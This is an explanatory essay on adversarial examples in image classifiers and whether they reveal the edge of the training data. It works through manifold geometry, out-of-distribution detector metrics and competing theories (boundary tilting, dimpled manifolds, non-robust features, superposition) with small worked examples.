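# Adversarial examples as probes of where in-distribution data ends

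## What the claim says and which boundaries it concerns

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, a photograph of a panda. The model labels the original "panda" and the altered copy something else, though a person cannot tell the two apart.

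One explanation of this failure is that the altered inputs lie just outside the region of real data, in directions that the training data never covered. If so, anyone with a trained model could compute thousands of adversarial examples and use them to train a detector to recognize where familiar input ends. Whether that works depends a good deal on how this boundary is defined.

### Classifiers and perturbations

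A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Image classifiers take their input as numbers. For example, a picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, so an MNIST classifier takes 784 numbers and returns a digit from 0 to 9. The *ambient space* is the space of all possible inputs, here every possible setting of the 784 values, nearly all of which look like television static.

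Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and set the attack up as a search for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong label, while every pixel stays within its legal range. On MNIST, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise some sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly labelled, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

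Faster recipes soon followed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the result back within ε of the original whenever it goes further. *Adversarial training* adds such inputs to the training set, usually with their original labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, the error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

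Researchers measure whether a change is "small" in several ways. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) gives the common choices as the number of changed pixels (L0), the Euclidean length of the change (L2) and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞). These measures can rank two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both. None of the three measures how noticeable a change is to a person or how far it moves an input from real data.

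### The surface that data lies on

Real photographs fill very little of the ambient space. Researchers commonly assume that they lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, the *data manifold*. A photograph of a face can vary as the head turns or the light moves, and each such change is a direction along the surface. The *codimension* is the number of ambient dimensions minus the number of manifold dimensions, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If the surface had 30 dimensions (an invented figure), the codimension would be 3,042.

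An *off-manifold adversarial example* lies off this surface, while an *on-manifold adversarial example* lies on it and keeps its true label but is still misclassified. For example, a classifier might misclassify a handwritten 3 with a slightly longer tail that a person still reads as a 3.

Suppose the ambient space is a plane and all the data lies on the horizontal axis between −1 and 1, so the codimension is 1. Taken literally, the data ends at every point of this segment, not just at its two tips, because moving up from any point by any amount leaves the data. The same is true of any surface of lower dimension than the ambient space. It has no interior in that space, because every ball around each of its points, however small, contains points off the surface.

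We can solve this by adding a tolerance, so that an input counts as part of the data if it lies within some distance δ of the segment. The data then occupies a thin region with an inside and an edge. The point (0, 0.1) is outside this region when δ = 0.05 and inside it when δ = 0.2. We can also set the tolerance in terms of probability, by keeping the region where the data is denser than some cutoff, but someone still has to choose the cutoff.

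For photographs, δ is hard to choose. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses distort images differently and that file compression leaves its own marks, so it is very hard to decide whether a given natural image is on the manifold. They add that "out-of-distribution" fits single images poorly, since a distribution is a property of a population. Rounding gives at least a lower limit for δ, because an 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. Even that limit is awkward for the hypothesis, because the perturbation in Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known demonstration was about the size of the smallest bit in such a file. A tolerance just wide enough to allow for rounding in every pixel would therefore place that adversarial example inside the data.

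### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier has to return one of its labels even for an input that fits none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to catch such inputs before the classifier labels them. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) distinguishes new classes, such as a radio transmitter absent from the training data, from familiar classes under new conditions, such as cars in snow. Researchers also commonly distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which do not.

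Most detectors compute a score from the classifier's internal activity and compare it with a threshold. Two numbers summarise how well this works. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random in-distribution input as more in-distribution than a random OOD input, so random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

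Suppose the training classes are cats and dogs, and a higher score means "more like the training data". Of twenty new photographs of cats and dogs, eighteen score 0.9, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0.2. Of ten photographs of horses, six score 0.1 and four score 0.7. AUROC is the share of the 200 possible pairings of a cat or dog with a horse in which the cat or dog scores higher. The eighteen high scorers outscore every horse, which gives 180 pairs, and the other two outscore six horses each, so the AUROC is 192 out of 200, or 96%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept 95% of the cats and dogs, which is nineteen of the twenty, so it is set at 0.6. Four of the ten horses also score above 0.6, so the FPR95 is 40% despite the high AUROC.

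Detectors have adjustable parameters, and setting them usually requires some *outliers*, meaning inputs labelled OOD when the detector is trained or tuned. The choice of outliers can greatly affect how well the detector works. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned a seven-parameter detector on one day's recordings of an unknown radio station and tested it on recordings of the same station from another day. It reached an AUROC of 45.0%, which is worse than chance, and an FPR95 of 99.5%. When they instead tuned it on transmitter classes held out of the training set, the AUROC was 93.2% and the FPR95 was 17.2%. Good outliers are hard to find because nobody knows beforehand what unfamiliar inputs will look like. Adversarial examples are an appealing source because they are very easy to make.

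### Three boundaries

The idea that adversarial examples mark "the boundary" conflates three sets of points. The *decision boundary* is where a classifier switches from one class to another. The *support boundary* is the edge of the region where the data distribution puts probability, given a stated tolerance. The *detector boundary* is where a detector switches from accepting an input as in-distribution to rejecting it. A perfect detector boundary would coincide with the support boundary, but a real one depends on the detector's form and on the outliers used to tune it. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi illustrate this with a sketch in which a curve separates the data from one small cluster of outliers but leaves much of the remaining space outside the data on the accepted side.

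An attack on a classifier is built to find the decision boundary. The search that Szegedy and colleagues defined includes the classifier, the wrong label and the legal pixel range, but no term for how probable the altered image is. A later attack, DeepFool, targets the boundary more explicitly. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, describe it as looking for the closest decision boundary and crossing it. FGSM does not stop at the boundary. It moves the image by an ε that the user chooses, which sets how far the output is from the original. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, note that people often choose ε by hand when they use FGSM inputs as outliers.

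The segment shows how far apart these boundaries can be. Suppose its left half is cats and its right half is dogs, and consider the dog at (0.5, 0).

- If the decision boundary is the vertical line through the origin, the shortest route to the label "cat" runs left along the segment for a distance of 0.5. It never leaves the data, and the points just past the line really are cats, so this attack yields no adversarial example at all.
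- If the decision boundary is a line through the origin that rises one unit for every five across, the classifier still labels every data point correctly. But now the shortest route goes almost straight up and meets the line near (0.48, 0.10), after a distance of only about 0.1. A point slightly beyond is an off-manifold adversarial example.

The two cases have the same data and the same support boundary, and differ only in the classifier. Flattening the line to a rise of one in fifty shrinks the distance to 0.01, again with no change in the data. Neither attack goes near the tip at (1, 0). Attacks may still land close to the support boundary if training tends to produce decision boundaries that run alongside the data, but that would be a fact about training and needs separate evidence.

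An attack on a detector finds the detector's boundary. Meng and Chen noted that an attacker who knows their defence can treat the defence and the classifier together as one new classifier. When they attacked the part of their system that repairs suspicious images, every example fooled it. No attack finds the support boundary directly, because an attack needs a function to optimize and nobody has the true data distribution as a function. An attack can use a model of that distribution instead, but it then finds the model's boundary.

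### Off the surface, or past its edge

An input can leave the data in two ways. The point (0, 0.1) is off the surface, directly above the middle of the segment, where data is plentiful. The point (1.5, 0) is still on the horizontal axis but past the end of the segment, where the data stops. With a tolerance of 0.05, both points count as out of distribution.

A photograph of an unseen class leaves the data in the way (1.5, 0) does. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, picture one large manifold of natural images, of which CIFAR-10 covers a part. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a sister collection with other classes, lie on the same manifold outside that part. They have ordinary lighting, edges and textures, and nothing about them is unnatural; they merely show things that the training data left out. An adversarial perturbation, in Malinin and Gales's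 picture, will probably push an image off the manifold altogether. (Past the edge need not mean far out. If the cats occupied −1 to −0.2 and the dogs 0.2 to 1, an unseen class could sit in the gap between them.)

A detector trained with the segment as data and points just above and below it as outliers can separate the two perfectly by rejecting everything more than 0.05 from the horizontal axis. But that rule accepts points beyond the segment's ends, such as (1.5, 0) and even (1,000, 0). A detector of another form, such as one that measures the distance to the nearest training point, would set a boundary at the ends without any outliers there, but that boundary would come from the detector's form, not from the adversarial examples.

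### The location, uncertainty and use claims

What people say about adversarial examples and the edge of the data breaks up into three claims.

The *location claim* is that adversarial inputs lie just off the data manifold. It can be tested on data whose manifold is known. The claim gains support if successful perturbations point mostly off the manifold and attacks confined to it mostly fail, and it loses support if confined attacks succeed about as easily as unconfined ones. Showing that adversarial inputs are off the manifold is only weak evidence, because thousands of directions lead off it and a random perturbation will leave it too.

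The *uncertainty claim* is that adversarial inputs lie in directions where the model is, or should be, uncertain. Whether the model is uncertain can be measured. Higher uncertainty at adversarial inputs than at both clean inputs and inputs with equally large random noise would support the claim, while confident mistakes, which Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014, are evidence against it. It is less clear whether the model should be uncertain. The lack of training data in those directions is a reason for doubt, but a picture of a panda with invisible noise added still shows a panda, so one could argue that the model should confidently answer "panda".

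The *use claim* is that training or tuning a detector on adversarial inputs puts its boundary where the data ends. If this is true, such a detector should do better on unseen kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) input than the same detector tuned on other outliers. A detector that learned to reject perturbed images of cats but still accepted images of horses would refute the claim.

Mondal and colleagues give a compact recent version of the argument. They write that adversarial perturbations move a sample into low-density regions of the data manifold and "thus" simulate OOD examples. The first half of that sentence is a location claim, and the second half, which "thus" presents as a consequence, is most of a use claim. The segment shows how the location claim could hold while the use claim fails. The reverse is also possible, since adversarial inputs could turn out to be useful outliers for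 reasons unrelated to where they lie. Mondal and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis and use it as a baseline for their own method.

### From pockets to detectors

Serban and colleagues trace the practice of deliberately fooling classifiers to 2004, when researchers altered spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found that tiny alterations were enough, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021).

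Szegedy and colleagues already suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets". These are so rare that a test set never contains one, but so densely spread that one lies near every test image, just as a rational number lies close to every real number. They offered this as a possible explanation and said they did not deeply understand how often such inputs appear.

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets. When they moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, they found wrong labels over long unbroken stretches, which fits broad regions better. They attributed the errors to the networks' nearly linear behaviour. But they kept and strengthened the link with the data, writing that correct classifications occur only on a thin manifold where the data occurs, and that most of the remaining space consists of adversarial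 examples and "rubbish" inputs that belong to no class.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the linear account and supplied the geometry used in the segment example. In their account, the data fills only a submanifold of image space, the class boundary extends beyond it, and adversarial examples exist where that boundary lies close to the data. This explanation depends on the boundary's position relative to the data and does not require the boundary to trace the data's edge.

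In 2017 the idea became a design principle when *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) explicitly assumed that adversarial samples do not lie on the data manifold. Feinman and colleagues argued that the perturbation must lead off the manifold because it makes no meaningful change to the image, whereas moving along the manifold can change what the image shows. This does not quite follow, because some movements along the manifold do not change the label, such as lengthening the tail on the 3, and a classifier can fail on those too.

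Feinman and colleagues built a detector that drew on both the location claim and the uncertainty claim. Its first signal was an estimate of how densely training examples of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. Its second was how much the network's answers varied over fifty runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time. They used the second signal to catch adversarial inputs that end up close to the data of the wrong class, which density alone would miss. On MNIST, the two signals together distinguished adversarial digits from clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 92.6%.

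MagNet, which Meng and Chen published that May, used the tolerance as a threshold on distance from the manifold. They estimated this distance with autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, trained only on normal images, and rejected inputs that exceeded the threshold. In October, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used probability instead of distance in *PixelDefend*. They proposed that adversarial examples largely lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution, and tested this with PixelCNN, a model that assigns a probability to a whole image pixel by pixel. PixelCNN typically gave adversarial images probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, although random noise of the same size also pushed images out of the distribution.

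Defences of this family performed poorly against attackers who knew about them. Kindermans and Staats, who call the underlying idea the off-manifold hypothesis, wrote in 2022 that such defences had a poor record. But a failed defence does not refute the location claim, since an attacker who targets a detector exploits the detector's boundary and not the data's. The detectors of 2017 also used the idea in the opposite direction from the use claim. They used a model of the data to catch adversarial examples. Under the use claim, one would start from adversarial examples and try to recover the edge of the data, which is harder because the attack chose those points using only the classifier.

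## Theories of why adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold

In the segment example, adversarial inputs appeared just above the data because the decision boundary ran almost alongside it. The example did not explain why training would produce such a boundary, but the simplest explanation involves only two weights.

### A weight that training never changes

Suppose all the training data lies on the line x₂ = 0, with one class at (1, 0), labelled 1, and the other at (−1, 0), labelled −1. A linear classifier computes

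f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and returns the sign of the result. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the label, the slopes are

∂loss/∂w₁ = (f(x) − y) · x₁
∂loss/∂w₂ = (f(x) − y) · x₂

Every training point has x₂ = 0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is always zero. Gradient descent brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random initial value. A different loss would change the factor f(x) − y in the gradient, but that factor would still be multiplied by x₂.

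Suppose w₂ started at 10. The classifier labels both training points correctly, and its decision boundary is the line x₁ + 10x₂ = 0. The shortest path from (1, 0) to that boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖ = 1/√101, or about 0.1, and ends near (0.99, −0.10). This path is nearly perpendicular to the line through the training points. If w₂ had started at 100, the path would be even closer to perpendicular and only about 0.01 long.

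The perturbation therefore points in the direction in which the data has no extent, but we can't learn anything about the data from its length. As in the segment example, the data is the same in both cases, and the tenfold difference in length comes entirely from a random starting weight. Even the direction is informative only when w₂ is large compared with w₁. With w₂ = 0.1, the shortest route has length 0.995 and runs almost along the line, to the midpoint between the classes.

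The attack also misses some regions outside the data. From (1, 0) it always moves down, because moving up makes the classifier more confident. The score is 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, 0.1). A detector that used these adversarial points as outliers would therefore have none above (1, 0), although the data ends as abruptly above that point as below it. It would also have none past the end of the data, such as at (5, 0). This mechanism therefore strongly supports the location claim but offers very little support for the use claim.

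### Weight decay and codimension

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Fitting the data pushes w₁ back up but has no effect on w₂. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999 and the learning rate is 0.1, w₂ falls from 10 to about 3.7 after 1,000 steps, and the shortest perturbation that flips the label grows from 0.1 to 0.26. After 5,000 steps, w₂ is about 0.07 and the shortest flip is almost 1, so weight decay has removed the adversarial example without any change to the data.

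Codimension has the opposite effect. Suppose there are c directions off the data instead of one, and the starting weight in each is typically about 0.1. Together these weights form a vector of length about 0.1 × √c. With w₁ = 1, the shortest perturbation that flips the classification has length 0.995 for c = 1, about 0.7 for c = 100 and about 0.1 for c = 10,000, because the attack can use all the small weights at once. It still reveals only one off-data direction, the one in which the random starting weights happen to point, and a detector would need to cover all 10,000.

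Real data rarely has exactly zero variance in any direction. If x₂ is random noise with variance v, unrelated to the label, each step of gradient descent shrinks w₂ by a fraction equal to the learning rate times v. With a learning rate of 0.1 and v = 0.0001, w₂ takes about 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value, while the error in w₁ falls by 10% at every step. Training that stops much earlier therefore leaves w₂ close to its starting value.

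### The same mechanism in a small network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved a version of this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, for a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron outputs a weighted sum of the input if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise (a "ReLU"). They assume two classes, data that lies exactly in a flat subspace through the origin, random starting weights of a standard size, and training that changes only the first layer. The off-data part of every first-layer weight then keeps its starting value, for the same reason that w₂ did.

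Their first theorem concerns the gradient of the network's output, which measures how fast the output changes as the input moves. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points off the data has length at least

√(½ × share of neurons active × share of dimensions off the data)

If half the neurons are active and 752 of 784 dimensions lie off the data, this is about 0.49. That is large, because an input with 784 entries of ordinary size has a length of about 28, and the network's output grows far more slowly than the input's length as the number of dimensions rises. A steep gradient doesn't guarantee that a perturbation can flip the predicted label, so a second theorem constructs one that does. This perturbation has the same direction for every input, except that its sign depends on which of the two labels the network predicts. Outliers made this way would all lie along a single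 line through each data point, so they would provide very little information about where the data ends. An ordinary gradient attack would usually take a different direction.

The second theorem requires at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d) off-data dimensions, where m is the number of hidden neurons and d is the number of inputs. For images of 784 pixels, that allows at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient theorem doesn't need it.

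They also showed that cutting the variance of the starting weights from 1/d to about 1/d² shrinks the off-data gradient so much that a perturbation would have to be roughly as long as the input itself to flip the prediction. Weight decay multiplies the bound on the gradient by the same shrinking factor as in the two-weight example.

The most important assumption is that the data manifold is flat. A circle in a plane also has codimension 1, but a direction that leaves the circle at one point runs along it at another. The data therefore varies in both directions, and gradient descent changes both weights. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. They show that common image datasets are close to flat in a loose sense, in that 153 directions hold 95% of the variance in MNIST and 216 hold 95% in CIFAR-10. The data still varies slightly in the remaining directions.

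### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin had already explained in 2016 how adversarial examples can arise from directions in which the data vary little, with an argument that doesn't depend on random starting weights. Their mathematics covers linear classifiers with two classes. They measure a classifier's vulnerability by the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the closer class average.

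If the data has no variance in some direction, a classifier's decision boundary can tilt along that direction by any angle short of 90° without changing the label of any data point. If the variance is small, few labels change. In one worked example, the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of 0.2% of the data. So for any accurate classifier, there is another that labels the data almost identically but has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to the data.

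That shows such classifiers exist, but not that training finds them. Tanay and Griffin argue that training finds them by overfitting. They made images whose left half was noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, learned to ignore the left half, so only repainting the right half changed its classification. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. An SVM without regularisation found an obscure direction that separated even the noise images by label. Its weight vector was about 87° from the reference, compared with about 3° with regularisation, and barely visible perturbations changed its classifications.

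Weakly regularised SVMs trained on MNIST 3s and 7s had decision boundaries that tilted along directions of low variance but never along directions of zero variance. Overfitting needs some variation to fit, and an SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it has no component in a direction that no image uses. Starting weights that training leaves unchanged would instead show up in exactly those empty directions. "Off the manifold" therefore covers directions where data is scarce, which overfitting can exploit, as well as directions where data is absent and only leftover starting weights would remain.

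The boundary tilting theory gives slightly more support to using adversarial examples as probes of where the data ends. Tanay and Griffin point out that an accurate boundary must stay more than about one standard deviation from the class average in the direction of the attack, or it would cut off a good part of the class. An attack that crosses the boundary has therefore moved beyond the bulk of the class in that direction. But the attack may go much further than the data does, and the data's width in that direction may itself be an accident. When they rescaled the MNIST images so that every direction had equal variance, rounding errors left a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the SVM relied heavily on those directions. Its test error was only 1.5%, yet it was fooled by perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸, which marked the edge of the rounding error.

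If adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary is tilted, an effective defense should reduce the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does this, so that attacks on the resulting network stay closer to real images. The network's greater robustness would then make it a poorer source of off-manifold outliers.

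### The codimension argument

The mechanisms so far depend on how a particular classifier learns. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) instead asked how much space surrounds the data and how much of it a training set can cover. They assume that each class has its own low-dimensional surface, that these surfaces don't intersect, and that every point within a distance ε of a surface should get that class's label. These points form a tube around the data. The paper defines an adversarial example as any point in this tube that the classifier mislabels, so a good part of the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold is built into the definition.

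One model of adversarial training assumes that the learner guarantees the right label only within ε of each training point. The guarantee then covers a ball around each point, and when the data manifold has high codimension, these balls fill almost none of the tube around it.

When the data surface has many off-surface dimensions, balls of radius ε around the training points cover little of the tube of points within ε of the surface. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its outer surface. With c off-surface dimensions, a typical point in the tube is about ε(1 − 1/c) from the data surface. At that distance, a ball around a training point reaches sideways only about ε√(2/c), which is 1.4% of ε for c = 10,000. Training points would have to be about that close together for their balls to meet near the tube's outer edge. The shortfall compounds with each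 dimension of the data surface. For ten-dimensional data, raising c from 100 to 10,000 divides the share of the tube that the balls can cover by about 7.5 billion.

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point handles high codimension much better than the ball-based learner does, because the region belonging to each training point extends far off the surface. For two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that the ball-based learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points for the same guarantee, which is about a thousand times as many when k = 20.

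The number of pixels alone explains little about adversarial vulnerability. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled their SVM were no less visible than before. But Tanay and Griffin had also added noise to every pixel, so the data varied along the extra dimensions, and the codimension argument doesn't predict greater vulnerability in that case.

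For the use claim, the argument raises a concern about coverage, because adversarial examples made from training images sample the space just outside the data sparsely, and a detector has to extrapolate to the rest. The theorem concerns what a learner can guarantee, so it doesn't show that the detector will extrapolate badly, and a real network doesn't behave arbitrarily outside the balls. The extra dimensions off the manifold also can't account for every adversarial example. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that some lie on the manifold, where codimension is irrelevant.

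### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe a decision boundary that follows the data. Their example has red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard on a horizontal plane in the middle of a cube. In their model, a trained network's decision boundary lies almost flat along the plane, dipping slightly below the red clusters and bulging slightly above the blue ones, instead of forming vertical walls between the clusters as one might expect.

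In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. The decision boundary, pictured as a sheet, starts at a random position relative to the plane that contains the data. Where the sheet passes above the plane, the red points are on the wrong side, so training pushes it down at those points and leaves it alone at the blue ones. Where it passes below, training pushes it up at the blue points. Nearly all these pushes are toward the plane, so the sheet soon lies close to it. In the second, slower phase, training adds the dimples that put each cluster on its proper side. The dimples can be shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction, because a small gap between the points and the sheet is then enough for a confident answer. This steepness makes the labels easy to fit, but it also means that a tiny vertical step can change them.

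The dimpled manifold model assumes that the data manifold is smooth and that training can use the space around it. The evidence for the model is experimental. The two-layer theorem, which came later, confirms the steep off-data slope for flat manifolds, but for a somewhat different reason. The slope in the theorem is left over from initialization, whereas in the model it develops during training. The two explanations are partly compatible, because later layers, whose weights the theorem holds fixed, can amplify the first layer's initial off-data weights. Shamir and colleagues also observe that in high dimensions a random boundary starts out close to the data, so the clinging phase is less needed to explain why the boundary ends up there.

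Of these theories, the dimpled model best supports using adversarial examples to probe where the data ends. If the decision boundary stays close to the data manifold everywhere, adversarial inputs will too, and a large set of them would trace the manifold's shape. Their distance from the manifold still depends on training. Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, which would move adversarial inputs further out around the same images. They also allow the boundary to differ greatly between networks in parts of the space without images, so the model provides no information about the region past the data's edge, where unseen classes lie.

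### Perturbations as real features

All of these accounts treat the perturbation as meaningless, a change that moves the input into a region where the classifier was never tested. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the perturbation often carries real information about the classes.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from the input. With labels y = ±1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within the allowed limit, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, and faint textures that people don't notice might be an example. Training a classifier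 only for accuracy does not penalize it for using non-robust features.

Their best-known experiment goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the classifier returns that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. To a person the new training set looks mislabelled: pictures of dogs carry the label "cat".
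4. Train a new classifier on these images alone and test it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

If the perturbations were meaningless, the new classifier should do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With randomly chosen targets, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

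Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations can contain faint traces of the target class's robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which each class always received the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong label for each class and do worse than chance on clean images. The classifier trained on this version still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet.

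This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on unused starting weights. In the two-weight example, an attack with random targets links the labels to x₂, and a new classifier will learn to use x₂. But x₂ is zero at every clean test point, so it doesn't help the classifier there. In general, a direction in which clean data never varies can't help classify clean data.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. This also suggests that adversarial examples depend partly on the features in the training images, and are not purely a by-product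 of how training shapes the classifier in regions without data.

Transfer, where adversarial examples computed for one network also fool another trained separately, is common and is a further problem for the purely geometric accounts. Two sets of random starting weights in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so perturbations that exploit one set should have little effect on the other. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by saying that both networks learned the same non-robust features. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main open problem for their model.

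#### The dimpled model's reply

Shamir and colleagues have an answer to the relabelling experiment. With cats and guacamole as the classes, the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images and ε above the guacamole images. The attack moves each cat image down by 2ε and labels it "guacamole", and moves each guacamole image up by 2ε and labels it "cat". A second network trained on these points has a boundary ε above the shifted cat images and ε below the shifted guacamole images. This is ε below the original cat images and ε above the original guacamole images, where the first network's boundary was, so the second network labels the clean images correctly.

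The reply assumes that the second network also puts "cat" on the upper side. With "cat" on the lower side, it could fit the relabelled points equally well and get every clean image wrong. In the two-weight example, carrying the attack twice as far as the boundary moves (1, 0) to about (0.98, −0.20), now labelled −1, and (−1, 0) to about (−0.98, 0.20), now labelled 1. The original weights (1, 10) fit these points, but so do the weights (−1, 0), which label all the clean data wrongly. Gradient descent started from zero finds a solution close to (−1, 0). The dimpled model therefore still needs an explanation of why real networks would put "cat" on the same side, which is the transfer problem again.

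#### Features and location together

Shamir and colleagues regard the two views as complementary and suggest that off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features. This can be true of directions in which the data varies only slightly, though not literally of directions in which it doesn't vary at all. If we change the example so that one class is at (1, 0.05) and the other at (−1, −0.05), each with a spread of about 0.01, the second coordinate becomes a feature that separates the classes perfectly but is reversed by a change of 0.1. An attack on a classifier that relies on this feature moves (1, 0.05) to (1, −0.05). Both coordinates of the new point are ordinary values, but no real data combines them.

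Adversarial examples can therefore lie off the data manifold even if perturbations consist of real features. In that case, the length of the perturbation reflects the data, because it depends on the gap between the classes in the faint feature. A detector trained on such points would learn to check whether faint and obvious features agree. This is a sensible test for tampering, but a photograph of an animal absent from the training data may pass it, because its faint and obvious features come from the same real scene.

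Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that don't transfer between networks and from which a new classifier learns nothing. Two sets of adversarial examples for the same network can therefore carry different amounts of information about the data, depending on the attack that produced them.

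### Superposition

A newer account looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 500 dimensions has room for 500 mutually perpendicular directions. If each input uses only a few features, a network can pack in many more by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is *superposition*, and its cost is interference. The value the network reads for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

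where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs most aᵢ are zero and the sum is small. Suppose, however, that a thousand features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and that an attacker raises each of them by 0.01. Each contributes only 0.001, but together they add 1 to the reading. If each feature has its own input coordinate, the whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of only 0.32.

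Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks with fewer hidden dimensions than classes, which forced the evidence for different classes to overlap. They derived the best perturbation from the overlaps and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. When they gave the network one hidden dimension per class, which removed the need for overlap, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because every change that flipped the network's answer also changed the true class.

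The account also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks, which the dimpled model does not. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the inputs were uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and the transfer rate rose to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues expect adversarial perturbations to generally leave the data manifold, because they activate features in combinations that natural data doesn't produce. They argue for this rather than measure it, but their argument doesn't require the manifold to be flat. If they are right, adversarial examples would reveal only the unusual combinations whose features interfere with each other in the attacked network, and would miss equally unusual combinations that don't interfere.

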